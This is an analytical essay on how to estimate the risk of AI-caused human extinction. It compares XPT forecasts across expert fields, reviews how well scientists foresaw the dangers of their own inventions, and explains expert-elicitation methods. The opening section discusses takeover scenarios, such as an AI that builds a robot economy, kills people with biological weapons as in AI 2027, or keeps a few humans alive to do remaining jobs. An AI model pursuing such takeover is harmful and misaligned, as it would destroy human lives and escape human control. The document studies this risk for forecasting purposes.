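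The number of robots an AI would need matters too. An AI that ran on chips humans had left behind, and kept only a few data centres and power stations going, might manage with a million robots, which is between three and four doublings away. Binder, Denain and Rivière don't estimate the minimum because they are interested in economic growth, but electrical engineers and people who run data centres could try.

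If even the fastest builders need six months for a factory, clever planning alone can't double the number of factories every week. Machines would have to grow more like bacteria, so the arguments about chemistry apply here too.

### The last few jobs

Automating an economy is different from surviving without people. Binder argues that a few jobs machines can't do would hardly slow growth, because people freed from other jobs could do them. If people were needed for one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers.

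An AI that had killed everyone would have no human workers. If machines could do 95% of the jobs in a power station, its owners would become rich, but an AI that relied on the station for electricity would shut down as soon as one of the other jobs needed doing. Extremely fast economic growth could therefore come years before an AI could safely do without people. An AI might also take over but keep a few people alive to do the remaining jobs, which might not count as extinction.

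In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, the AI waits for a large robot economy and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. On Denain and Rivière's more optimistic figures, the world would have fewer than about ten million humanoid robots by then. The scenario therefore requires a superintelligence that can either build much faster than human engineers or survive with fewer machines.

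The AI might not have to build any of this in secret. Companies would want robots for profit and governments would want them for defence, and Binder doubts that a ban would last, because any country that allowed them would soon be far richer. People would easily notice twenty giant robot factories, but they would probably welcome them.

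## What specialists outside AI estimate

If AI specialists overrate the danger because they misjudge war, disease and industry, people who specialise in those subjects should give lower estimates of AI extinction. Participants from every field answered the same question in the XPT, so their estimates can be compared. The experts included 32 AI specialists, 12 people who worked on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, nine on climate, and 15 who studied long-run risks to humanity in general.

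A low estimate from these experts would be hard to interpret. A virologist might give one because of what they know about viruses, or because they know little about AI and doubt that it could ever design a virus. An estimate as high as the AI specialists' would be more informative, because it would then be hard to attribute the AI specialists' estimate to their ignorance of virology.

### Nuclear experts on AI, and AI specialists on nuclear war

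Hadshar's write-up gives median estimates of the probability of AI-caused extinction for AI specialists and superforecasters, but not for the other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute has published the raw forecasts and each expert's specialty in *xpt-lib*, so anyone can calculate medians by field. One calculation for the nuclear experts gives 0.075% by 2030, 1.2% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, but the published account is garbled, so it is unclear whether these figures are for extinction by AI or by nuclear war.

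The higher figures for the nuclear experts can't be their estimates for nuclear war, because the Forecasting Research Institute put their medians for that at 0.02%, 0.12% and 0.55%. The higher figures are most likely their estimates for AI, and the last one matches the AI specialists' own estimate of 3%. If so, the nuclear experts were as worried about AI as the AI specialists were. We wouldn't expect that if the AI specialists' estimate came from ignorance of other fields.

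The experts' estimate of extinction from any cause is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the probability at 6% by 2100. That median covers all the fields, and only 32 of the 80 experts were AI specialists. If everyone answered, at least 40 experts gave 6% or more, so at least eight of them worked outside AI. Those experts may have been thinking partly of pathogens, but probably not much of nuclear war, because the nuclear medians were so low.

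We can also run the test in reverse by comparing how nuclear experts and people from other fields answered the nuclear questions. The table adds the AI figures and gives each group's extinction median as a share of its catastrophe median.

| Risk | Who answered | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI specialists | 12% | 3% | 25% |
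| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear | 13 nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Nuclear | About 45 experts in other fields | 8% | 0.19% | 2% |
| Nuclear | About 15 general risk experts | 7.24% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Nuclear | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

More than half of the "experts in other fields" must have been AI specialists, because the tournament had only 21 biological and climate experts. This mixed group agreed with the nuclear experts about the chance of a nuclear catastrophe, but its estimate of the chance of extinction from nuclear war was only about a third of theirs. So there is no sign here that AI specialists exaggerate how easily a war could kill everyone.

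The last column is only a rough guide, since dividing one median by another doesn't give the median person's view. But it helps show where the AI specialists and superforecasters disagree about AI. The specialists' estimate of catastrophe was 5.6 times the superforecasters', while their implied chance that a catastrophe becomes an extinction was only 1.4 times as high. If the specialists underestimated the chance that people on remote islands would survive, the superforecasters did so nearly as much. Most of the gap is about whether AI would kill a tenth of humanity, which depends on both AI and institutions.

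For nuclear war, by contrast, the nuclear experts' estimate of catastrophe was twice the superforecasters', but their implied chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction was nearly four times as high. The institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a war. Some forecasters discounted research on nuclear winter because many of the scientists behind it had campaigned for arms control.

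The nuclear figures also make the original test harder to interpret. Nuclear experts put the probability of extinction by nuclear war about three times as high as experts in other fields did, though slightly lower than the general risk experts did. AI specialists may likewise rate the risk from AI higher than most other experts would simply because it is their subject. If biologists gave a lower figure for AI than AI specialists do, the difference might reflect this tendency rather than any insight from biology.

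### Four months in the same teams

The experts' answers weren't independent. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explains that the experts first made private forecasts and then worked in teams that mixed all the fields. AI specialists may therefore have had considerable influence on a nuclear expert's final estimate for AI.

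The other participants may also have influenced the AI specialists. The AI specialists' median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in their private forecasts to 3% by the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The AI specialists spent months with experts on pathogens and nuclear war, and then with superforecasters, so we'd expect their estimate to fall if they had started out misjudging those subjects. But Karger says that news about AI safety during the tournament could also explain the fall, and warns against reading much into its statistical significance. The private forecasts would be better for comparing fields.

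### Who signed up and who stayed

About 500 people applied to take part as experts. Karger calls those selected "a convenience sample" of people willing to spend four months on the project, and doesn't claim that they represent experts in general. Of these experts, 42% had been to an effective altruism meetup, and 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters, so a nuclear expert with that background is not much of an outsider to the debate about AI.

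About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The medians still cover 29 or 30 of the 32 AI specialists, so they presumably include answers that some specialists gave before dropping out.

A commenter on the institute's announcement thought signing up was a much stranger decision for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already forecasts as a hobby. Experts willing to argue for months with strangers about the end of the world may be unusually open to odd ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The commenter suggested recruiting academics in unrelated fields to see whether those who agreed to take part also gave high estimates.

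Some of the selection probably worked in the opposite direction. Karger says the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to join a tournament. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so those who did join may be more worried than superforecasters in general.

### Outlook or knowledge?

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. One explanation is that some people expect the worst from every technology. If so, a biologist's estimate for AI would reflect the biologist's temperament more than their knowledge of biology.

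Karger offers two other explanations. People may disagree about how fragile the world is and how well governments respond to any emergency, which would affect their estimates of all the risks. Or they may expect AI to make pathogens and nuclear war more dangerous, so that a single belief about AI raises all three estimates. Karger says one can't tell from the tournament whether people believe the world is fragile or are simply pessimistic.

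Pessimism can't be the whole explanation. The tournament also asked about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, where there is a long record of past events to work from. The experts and superforecasters gave almost the same answer, about 0.004% by 2100. If the experts were just gloomy, or bad at handling small probabilities, they should have given a higher figure here too.

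The sceptics in the institute's 2023 study put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Such outcomes included extinction and the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The two groups differed far more about when AI would become dangerous than about whether it would.

There is also some evidence of motivated reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. They think this pattern is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will be able to prove them wrong for decades. The five AI specialists who were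 best at predicting other participants' answers gave a median probability of 0.24% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, though five people are too few to conclude much from.

### Small groups and enormous spreads

The medians also don't show how much people within each group disagreed. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding six who answered exactly zero. Apart from two outliers, the AI specialists' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. Their estimates of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The general risk experts disagreed least, though their estimates still differed by a factor of ten to a hundred.

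When answers vary this much, a median from a dozen people is very uncertain. If the 12 biological experts were a random sample of their profession, we could be about 96% confident that the profession's median lay between their third-lowest and third-highest answers. Those two answers could easily differ by a factor of 100. The nuclear experts' apparent 3% is just as uncertain, so it doesn't show that nuclear experts in general agree with AI specialists.

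Agreement on a few per cent may not mean much. The institute put the same questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, close to the AI specialists' 3%. When the researchers then showed the same people examples of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning at about one in 300,000, the median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

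Many people evidently say "2%" when they mean "very unlikely". Karger recalls that Lina Khan, a lawyer who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI extinction and put its probability at around 15%. The public gave a lower figure when shown examples of probabilities, but that figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because several people picked the smallest example. At the time of the interview, nobody had tried showing the examples to the experts or superforecasters. If nuclear experts and AI specialists both give a small percentage when they think something is unlikely but possible, their answers could match even if their reasoning differs.

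### Broader panels

The LEAP panel, which includes economists and policy researchers, is closer to a mix of professions. Its median estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2100 are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Both are below the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave without assuming anything about the pace of progress. The lower estimates would be consistent with specialists outside AI being less worried. But the two surveys were four years apart and recruited participants differently, so the panel's professions may not explain the difference.

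A comparison between the professions within LEAP would be much better evidence, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey gives only medians for all the experts combined. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Some of those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. That makes it harder to say which profession to ask.

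The World Economic Forum's 2025 survey is much larger and has no particular connection with effective altruism. More than 1,300 people from universities, business, government and civil society ranked the most serious risks of the coming decade. They put extreme weather first and harm from AI several places lower. The forum's discussion of AI is mostly about jobs and military misuse. The survey had no question about the probability of extinction, though, and someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone by 2100 could still rank floods and heatwaves as the greater risk for the next ten years.

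### A sample that could settle it

A better study would need many more people. Suppose the answers in each field follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and typically vary by a factor of ten in either direction. The median of n answers then has a standard error of about 1.25/√n orders of magnitude. With 12 biologists and 29 AI specialists, researchers would have a good chance of detecting a difference between the fields only if one median were about 16 times the other. To detect a threefold difference, they would need about 110 people from each field.

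Researchers should select specialists at random from people who have recently published papers in each field, and pay them well enough that most agree to take part. Relying on volunteers who already care about extinction would repeat the XPT's selection bias, however large the sample. Each specialist should answer privately before any discussion, and the researchers should randomly vary whether the question uses percentages or odds.

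The researchers would also have to account for ignorance of AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. The same is probably true of virologists. The researchers could brief a random half of each group on what AI can do and why some people fear it, along with the best objections. If the briefing raised the biologists' estimates to match the AI specialists', their earlier doubts would have had little to do with biology.

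Above all, the questions should cover individual steps toward extinction as well as extinction itself. Researchers could describe an AI with particular abilities and ask both biologists and AI specialists how likely it is that this AI could make a pathogen that kills everyone. If AI specialists said 20% and biologists said 1%, that would be good evidence that AI specialists overestimate the probability of this step, whatever either group thought about alignment.

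The XPT also included one question suited to economists. The AI specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Asking a hundred growth economists to forecast growth under the same assumptions about AI could help show how much of that gap comes from different views of AI and how much from different views of how economies absorb new technology.

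## How well scientists have foreseen the dangers of their own inventions

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AI extinction by 2100, but some of the warnings scientists have given about their own discoveries are old enough to check. Most combined a technical forecast of what the invention could do with a societal forecast of how governments, armies or companies would use it. It makes sense to score the two separately, because a scientist can correctly predict how powerful a bomb will be and still be wrong about how governments will use it.

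### Rutherford and Szilard

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that hopes of getting energy from splitting atoms were "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). He had good reason to doubt it. Physicists split nuclei by firing protons at them, and because nearly all the protons missed, the process used far more energy than it released. But there was another way to get energy from splitting atoms, and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

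Rutherford's technical forecast was therefore wrong, but his view of society holds up better. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release atomic energy before they had learned to live in peace.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in London, read about the speech and soon realized that if an element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would keep growing by itself. He patented the idea in 1934 and had the British Admiralty keep it secret because he saw that it could lead to a bomb. He was right about the physics and the military interest, though he didn't know which element would work until other scientists discovered the fission of uranium in 1938.

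Szilard and his colleagues were less accurate about Germany. They pressed for an American bomb largely because they feared a German one, and by 1945 it was clear that the German project had never got nearly as far as the American one.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, a committee of seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago advised the US government against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they began by disclaiming any authority on national or international policy, and wrote that statesmen and international lawyers would have to study how to control the weapon. Ballantyne recommends this sort of modesty, but they still made several political forecasts.

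Their technical forecasts were mostly good. They said the bomb could not stay secret because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics, and that a country as large as Russia was very likely to have uranium. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after that forecast.

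They left out the hydrogen bomb, although others in the Manhattan Project had been studying it since 1942, and this affected their advice. They thought that if governments couldn't agree on controls, the only effective protection was to spread American industry and city-dwellers across the country. They expected the larger bombs of the next decade to destroy over ten square miles each. By their own figures, such a bomb would have the power of roughly 120,000 tons of TNT, since the area destroyed grows more slowly than the explosive power. In 1954 the United States tested a bomb more than a hundred times as powerful as that, and scattered factories would have been much less safe from it.

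The scientists' forecasts about society were mixed. They correctly predicted an arms race, but thought it would probably lead to war and doubted that fear of retaliation would keep the peace. They hoped that if America kept the bomb hidden, its rivals would enter the race late and have to guess whether such a weapon worked. But the Soviet Union had begun work on the physics during the Second World War and had several well-placed spies in the Manhattan Project, as the historian Michael Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

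Other physicists on the project expected the opposite. Morrison and Weisskopf (1985), in *MIT and the Bomb Forty Years Later*, recall a belief that such powerful weapons would make wars impossible. Both groups knew how the bomb worked, but they couldn't work out from that whether it would start wars or prevent them. Weisskopf wrote in *Physics Today* (1978) that once nature turned out to allow an explosive chain reaction, politics determined what happened next. The chemist Linus Pauling disagreed. In an interview quoted in *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015), he called nuclear war "very much a matter of science" and said this gave scientists a special responsibility. That is a good reason for scientists to speak up about what a nuclear war would do, but it doesn't make them better at predicting whether one will happen.

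### Snow's certainty

C. P. Snow trained as a physicist at Cambridge and helped select scientists for Britain's atomic bomb project before becoming famous as a novelist. In May 1939 he argued that people were exaggerating how much damage ordinary bombing would do, and according to the introduction to his book *The Physicists* (1980), he turned out to be right during the war.

In 1960 C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at the most, and said, "That is the certainty" (Mueller 2003, *Blip or Step Function?*). He also predicted that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years. China tested its first bomb in 1964, but no other country tested its first within those six years.

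Snow reasoned statistically that if enough countries had enough bombs, one would eventually go off through accident, folly or madness. But predicting when requires knowing the yearly risk. To be 95% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow would have had to assume a yearly risk of about 26%. At that rate, the chance of reaching 2026 without an explosion would have been about one in 400 million.

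So Snow was badly overconfident, but the lack of a nuclear attack since 1945 doesn't show that the danger was small. If the risk had been a constant 3.6% a year over that time, there would still have been a 5% chance of getting this far without one. That rate is about 31% per decade, so someone who had told Snow's audience the chance was one in four could have been right.

The political scientist John Mueller is more reassuring in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018). None of the expected disasters has occurred, so he thinks either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks were overstated. Nina Tannenwald replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that there have been enough near misses to show the danger was real. In 1966 and 1968, for example, American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain and Greenland. The conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off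 and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

People who knew politics well made mistakes similar to Snow's, so his is poor evidence that physicists are unusually bad at politics. Mueller quotes the American diplomat Joseph Grew, who in 1945 thought a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". The political scientist Hans Morgenthau said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1964, but only five did.

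The nuclear physicist Theodore Taylor made another mistaken forecast in the early 1970s, when he called the problem of terrorists with atomic bombs "immediate". *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he explained at length how easy it would be to steal the material and make a bomb. He may have underestimated the difficulty. Terrorist groups also seem to have had only limited interest in trying, and his training as a physicist gave him no special way of knowing that.

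### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

During the war, Manhattan Project physicists also wondered whether a bomb might heat the air so much that its nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. If this could happen, one test would kill everyone, no matter how governments behaved or how remote the islands people lived on, so for this one danger physicists could ignore the non-technical links.

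Before the first atomic bomb test, Manhattan Project scientists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the case that it couldn't. The reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The air gains energy when nuclei fuse. It loses energy mainly through radiation that electrons give off as they pass close to nuclei, which escapes because air is transparent to it.

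Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists made pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that nuclei energetic enough to touch would always react, and that all the energy released would stay nearby. Even then, they found that energy losses always exceeded gains, according to the passage of their summary reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

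The margin was uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb could make enough air that hot. By their figures, the smallest ball of air that could keep burning would have a radius of 57 metres, and heating it would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb fuel, compared with about one kilogram in the first test.

This argument is much stronger than a hunch because other physicists could check every step and see in which direction each assumption shifted the result. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still wanted more work done because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1979, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed that neither the air nor the oceans could burn in this way.

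Their caution was sensible, because weapons scientists got another calculation badly wrong. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release about six megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium in the bomb would hardly react. The fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. An error that large, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the safety margin of 1.6 if the assumptions about nitrogen hadn't been so pessimistic.

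The physicists also needed help with questions that went beyond nuclear reactions. In *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, Reines (1947) calculated how much radioactivity a large number of explosions would spread around the world. He thought his answer was probably good only to a factor of 20, and suggested that a meteorologist should consider how slowly air mixes between the northern and southern hemispheres. Teller had made a similar point about politics in a letter to Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He thought the real danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour, and saw no danger that it would ignite the air.

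### The bomb that came too soon

Scientists have also underestimated dangers. After the war, American officials urgently wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and most of the people best placed to predict this expected it later than it came. All the forecasts in the table except the Franck committee's come from Gordin.

| Forecaster | When | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
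| Franck committee | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949, to overcome the American lead |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | Perhaps 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of Los Alamos | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest |
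| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953 |
| **Actual date** | | **August 1949** |

Groves, an engineer, knew more about the project than anyone else on this list but made one of the worst forecasts. He knew that the United States controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, and he thought the ruined Soviet economy could not build the necessary industry. Many physicists gave earlier dates because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and respected them.

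But Gordin doesn't think the physicists understood the problem better. The main obstacles to the Soviet project were uranium and industry, as Groves expected. Groves hadn't allowed for Stalin's ability to force a starving country to put the bomb first, and to take factories from Eastern Europe to help build it. The physicists came closer to the right date partly because they gave less weight to obstacles that Stalin overcame by terror. A specialist in Soviet politics might have anticipated what Stalin could do, though the CIA presumably employed some, and its estimate was wrong by four years.

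Gordin adds that many of the forecasts were too vague to score properly. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, testing one, or being able to drop one on America. The Franck committee's forecast was vague too, since overcoming a head start isn't clearly the same as testing a bomb. Szilard sat on that committee, and only four months later he gave Congress a figure of six years.

The vagueness also made experts seem to agree more than they did. People said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, for reasons that sometimes contradicted each other. Gordin warns that forecasts of artificial general intelligence have the same problem. He adds that the Soviet bomb should have been much easier to predict than artificial general intelligence, because the Americans already knew how to build a bomb and had only one rival to watch.

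### Biologists at Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Others feared that such experiments could make germs resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins.

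In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to pause the riskiest experiments with recombinant DNA. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that work could resume under safety rules that were stricter for potentially more dangerous experiments. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health issued binding rules for the research it funded.

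The technical fears turned out to be exaggerated. When researchers fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, the mice didn't become infected. The institutes began relaxing the rules in 1979, and Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists had since done countless experiments without a reported incident.

The organisers deliberately kept biological warfare off the agenda. At about that time, the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering to make antibiotic-resistant germs. The biologists therefore overestimated the danger of accidents, which they were well qualified to assess, and set aside a real political danger. They may have been right to leave it out, since trying to cover both subjects might have kept the meeting from settling either, but anyone who relied on their agenda for a list of dangers would have missed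 biological warfare.

### Machines and jobs

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who helped found the study of automatic control, expected automatic factories within a decade or two. In 1950 he warned that they would cause unemployment so severe that the Depression of the 1930s would seem like a joke. Factories did become much more automatic, but American unemployment stayed below 8% throughout the 1950s and 1960s.

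Wiener's 1960 warning in *Science* looks much better. He wrote that people using a machine they couldn't interrupt in time had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. He gave no date or probability, so nobody can score the warning as a forecast, but it describes a problem that alignment researchers now work on.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2021 AI could match radiologists in studies of some narrow tasks, such as finding signs of one disease on one kind of scan, but it couldn't interpret the full range of images they read. His five-year forecast was therefore too early.

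The advice to stop training radiologists was further off. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors in the country. The Mayo Clinic employed over 50% more of them than in 2016. Hinton told *The New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis.

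Even an AI that read scans perfectly might not have put radiologists out of work, because they also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and talk to patients. If reading scans takes a third of their time and AI does all of it, each radiologist can handle 50% more patients. If cheaper scans then lead doctors to order 50% more of them, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. How many scans doctors order, and who is legally responsible for a missed tumour, are questions for health economists and lawyers.

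Hinton's mistake clearly shows that someone can understand a technology very well and still wrongly predict which work people will keep doing. It is weak evidence about the accuracy of his extinction estimate, though, because it is only one forecast, and he expected too much of AI when many of his colleagues expected too little.

### Why the record is hard to score

People remember these cases because they make good stories, so they aren't a fair sample. A historian could choose Szilard to show that scientists foresee dangers well, or Snow to show that they don't. Mueller assembled his list of failed predictions to argue that people worry too much about rare disasters. When physicists on the same project expect opposite things of the bomb, some are bound to look wise later.

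Warnings can also prevent what they predict. Suppose a warning correctly says that a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if nobody acts, and governments respond by reducing the chance to 5%. The chance that no disaster happens is then 95%, compared with 100% if the warning was baseless, so the absence of a disaster is very weak evidence that the warning was wrong. It would be much stronger evidence if governments had ignored the warning.

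People whose predictions of disaster fail can say that their warnings prevented it. Mueller calls this the Y2K effect, after the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Optimists who turn out to be wrong have no such excuse, so forecasters who care about their reputations have a reason to exaggerate the danger. But sometimes the excuse is true. Mueller accepts that concern about nuclear weapons led to better safety practices, and *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, a generally sympathetic reader's commentary on his book, suggests that he somewhat underrates the effect of efforts to control the weapons.

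When a feared disaster doesn't happen, relaxing the precautions can help show whether they prevented it or the fears were excessive. Biologists relaxed the Asilomar rules on recombinant DNA research and nothing went wrong, which is good evidence that the original fears were excessive. Nobody has tried the same test with nuclear weapons because it would be too dangerous.

Every past prediction that humanity would be extinct by now has failed, but the record would contain only failures however good the reasons for the predictions were, because nobody would be alive to record a success. A long list of such failures is therefore weaker evidence against extinction forecasts than it looks.

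A fair study would start from a list of important inventions, find everything their inventors publicly predicted, and score it all. Nobody seems to have done this for warnings about danger. The closest is probably Richard Albright's 2002 review of 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 for the rest of the century. Judges rated about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications as correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. This is weak evidence of how well scientists foresee harm, because Kahn and Wiener were professional futurists rather than inventors, and their list was mostly about what people would invent.

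In these cases, scientists often recognised a serious danger before other people did, and they could sometimes settle a purely technical question by calculation. They were much less reliable at predicting dates and how society would respond, though the diplomats, politicians and intelligence analysts of the time were often wrong about these too. On this record, a warning like Hubinger's is a good reason to investigate the danger, but its timeline of "within the next decade" is its least reliable part.

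## Pooling experts from several fields by structured methods

Nuclear safety engineers also have to estimate the chance of disasters that are too rare to estimate by counting past cases, and no single profession understands a whole reactor accident. Some specialists know how pumps fail, and others know how molten fuel behaves or how much pressure a concrete building can take. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, combined their judgments in NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of five power plants. The study used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining and combining probabilities from experts.

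### A reactor accident in stages

The NRC's analysts divided an accident into stages, from the first equipment failure to the harm to people living nearby. They used event trees to work out what might happen after the reactor core was damaged. An event tree starts with one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. For example, hydrogen in the building might or might not catch fire. Analysts multiply the conditional probabilities along each path, as with the six links to extinction, then add the results for all paths with the same ending.

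Seven panels of three to ten specialists judged the most uncertain questions, and no panel had to judge the whole accident. One panel estimated how far the pressure would rise when molten fuel broke out of the reactor vessel, and another estimated how much pressure the building could withstand.

Between stages, the analysts sorted the many possible accidents into a few groups, so that the next set of specialists could treat all the accidents in a group alike. In one example, the chance of core damage from causes other than fires and earthquakes was about 1 in 24,000 a year, and about two-thirds of that came from losing the outside electricity supply. The specialists on the next stage needed to know only what condition the power failure had left the plant in, not why the power had failed.

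The experts practised giving probabilities on questions with known answers, then had one to four months to prepare. They met to discuss their methods but kept their estimates to themselves, so nobody would drift towards the group's view. Each then gave estimates in a private interview, and the analysts weighted the experts equally.

Even in this very thorough study, the analysts didn't ask a panel how likely people were to follow instructions to evacuate. Instead, their main calculation assumed that 99.5% of people within ten miles would evacuate, and they repeated it for other responses, including no immediate evacuation.

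### Delphi and IDEA

The NRC's procedure was made for reactors, but there are general protocols for any subject. The Delphi method is the best known:

1. Each expert answers the questions anonymously and gives reasons.
2. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons.
3. The experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds.
4. If they still disagree, the organisers can average the answers.

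Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to dominate, but people may still move towards the middle just because others are there.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a conversation and doesn't aim for agreement:

1. Each expert looks into the question and privately gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth.
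2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who looks for misunderstandings and new evidence.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers average the second estimates.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested this on 76 people, randomly divided into eight groups, who predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish density and water temperature. The pooled estimates were almost always better than individual ones, and the second round improved both. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, the protocol has also performed well compared with prediction markets in early studies.

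### Cooke's model

Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that the organisers mix the questions they care about with test questions from the same field, whose answers they already know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

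The organisers then give each expert two scores. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. On ten questions, such an expert should miss about one, with a 7% chance of missing three or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, because anyone can avoid missing by giving uselessly wide ones. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

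TU Delft's *The calibration score of the DM (2)*, part of an online course, uses an invented example with five test questions. The table shows the ranges that two of the experts gave.

| True value | Expert B's range | Expert C's range |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 to 34 | 20 to 28 |
| 11 | 8 to 11 | 10 to 15 |
| 68 | 60 to 90 | 65 to 70 |
| 47 | 20 to 45 (miss) | 42 to 46 (miss) |
| 31 | 30 to 40 | 32 to 35 (miss) |

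Expert B missed once and scores 0.608 for accuracy and 0.558 for information, which multiply to 0.339. Expert C missed twice and scores 0.327 for accuracy, but 1.354 for information because C's ranges were narrower, for a product of 0.443. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.782, gives B a weight of 43% and C a weight of 57%. If B gave some event a 10% chance and C gave it 40%, the combined estimate would be about 27%, compared with 25% under equal weights.

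Narrow ranges increase an expert's weight only if the expert is reasonably accurate. A third expert in the example gave the narrowest ranges overall but missed the true value all five times, and so got almost no weight.

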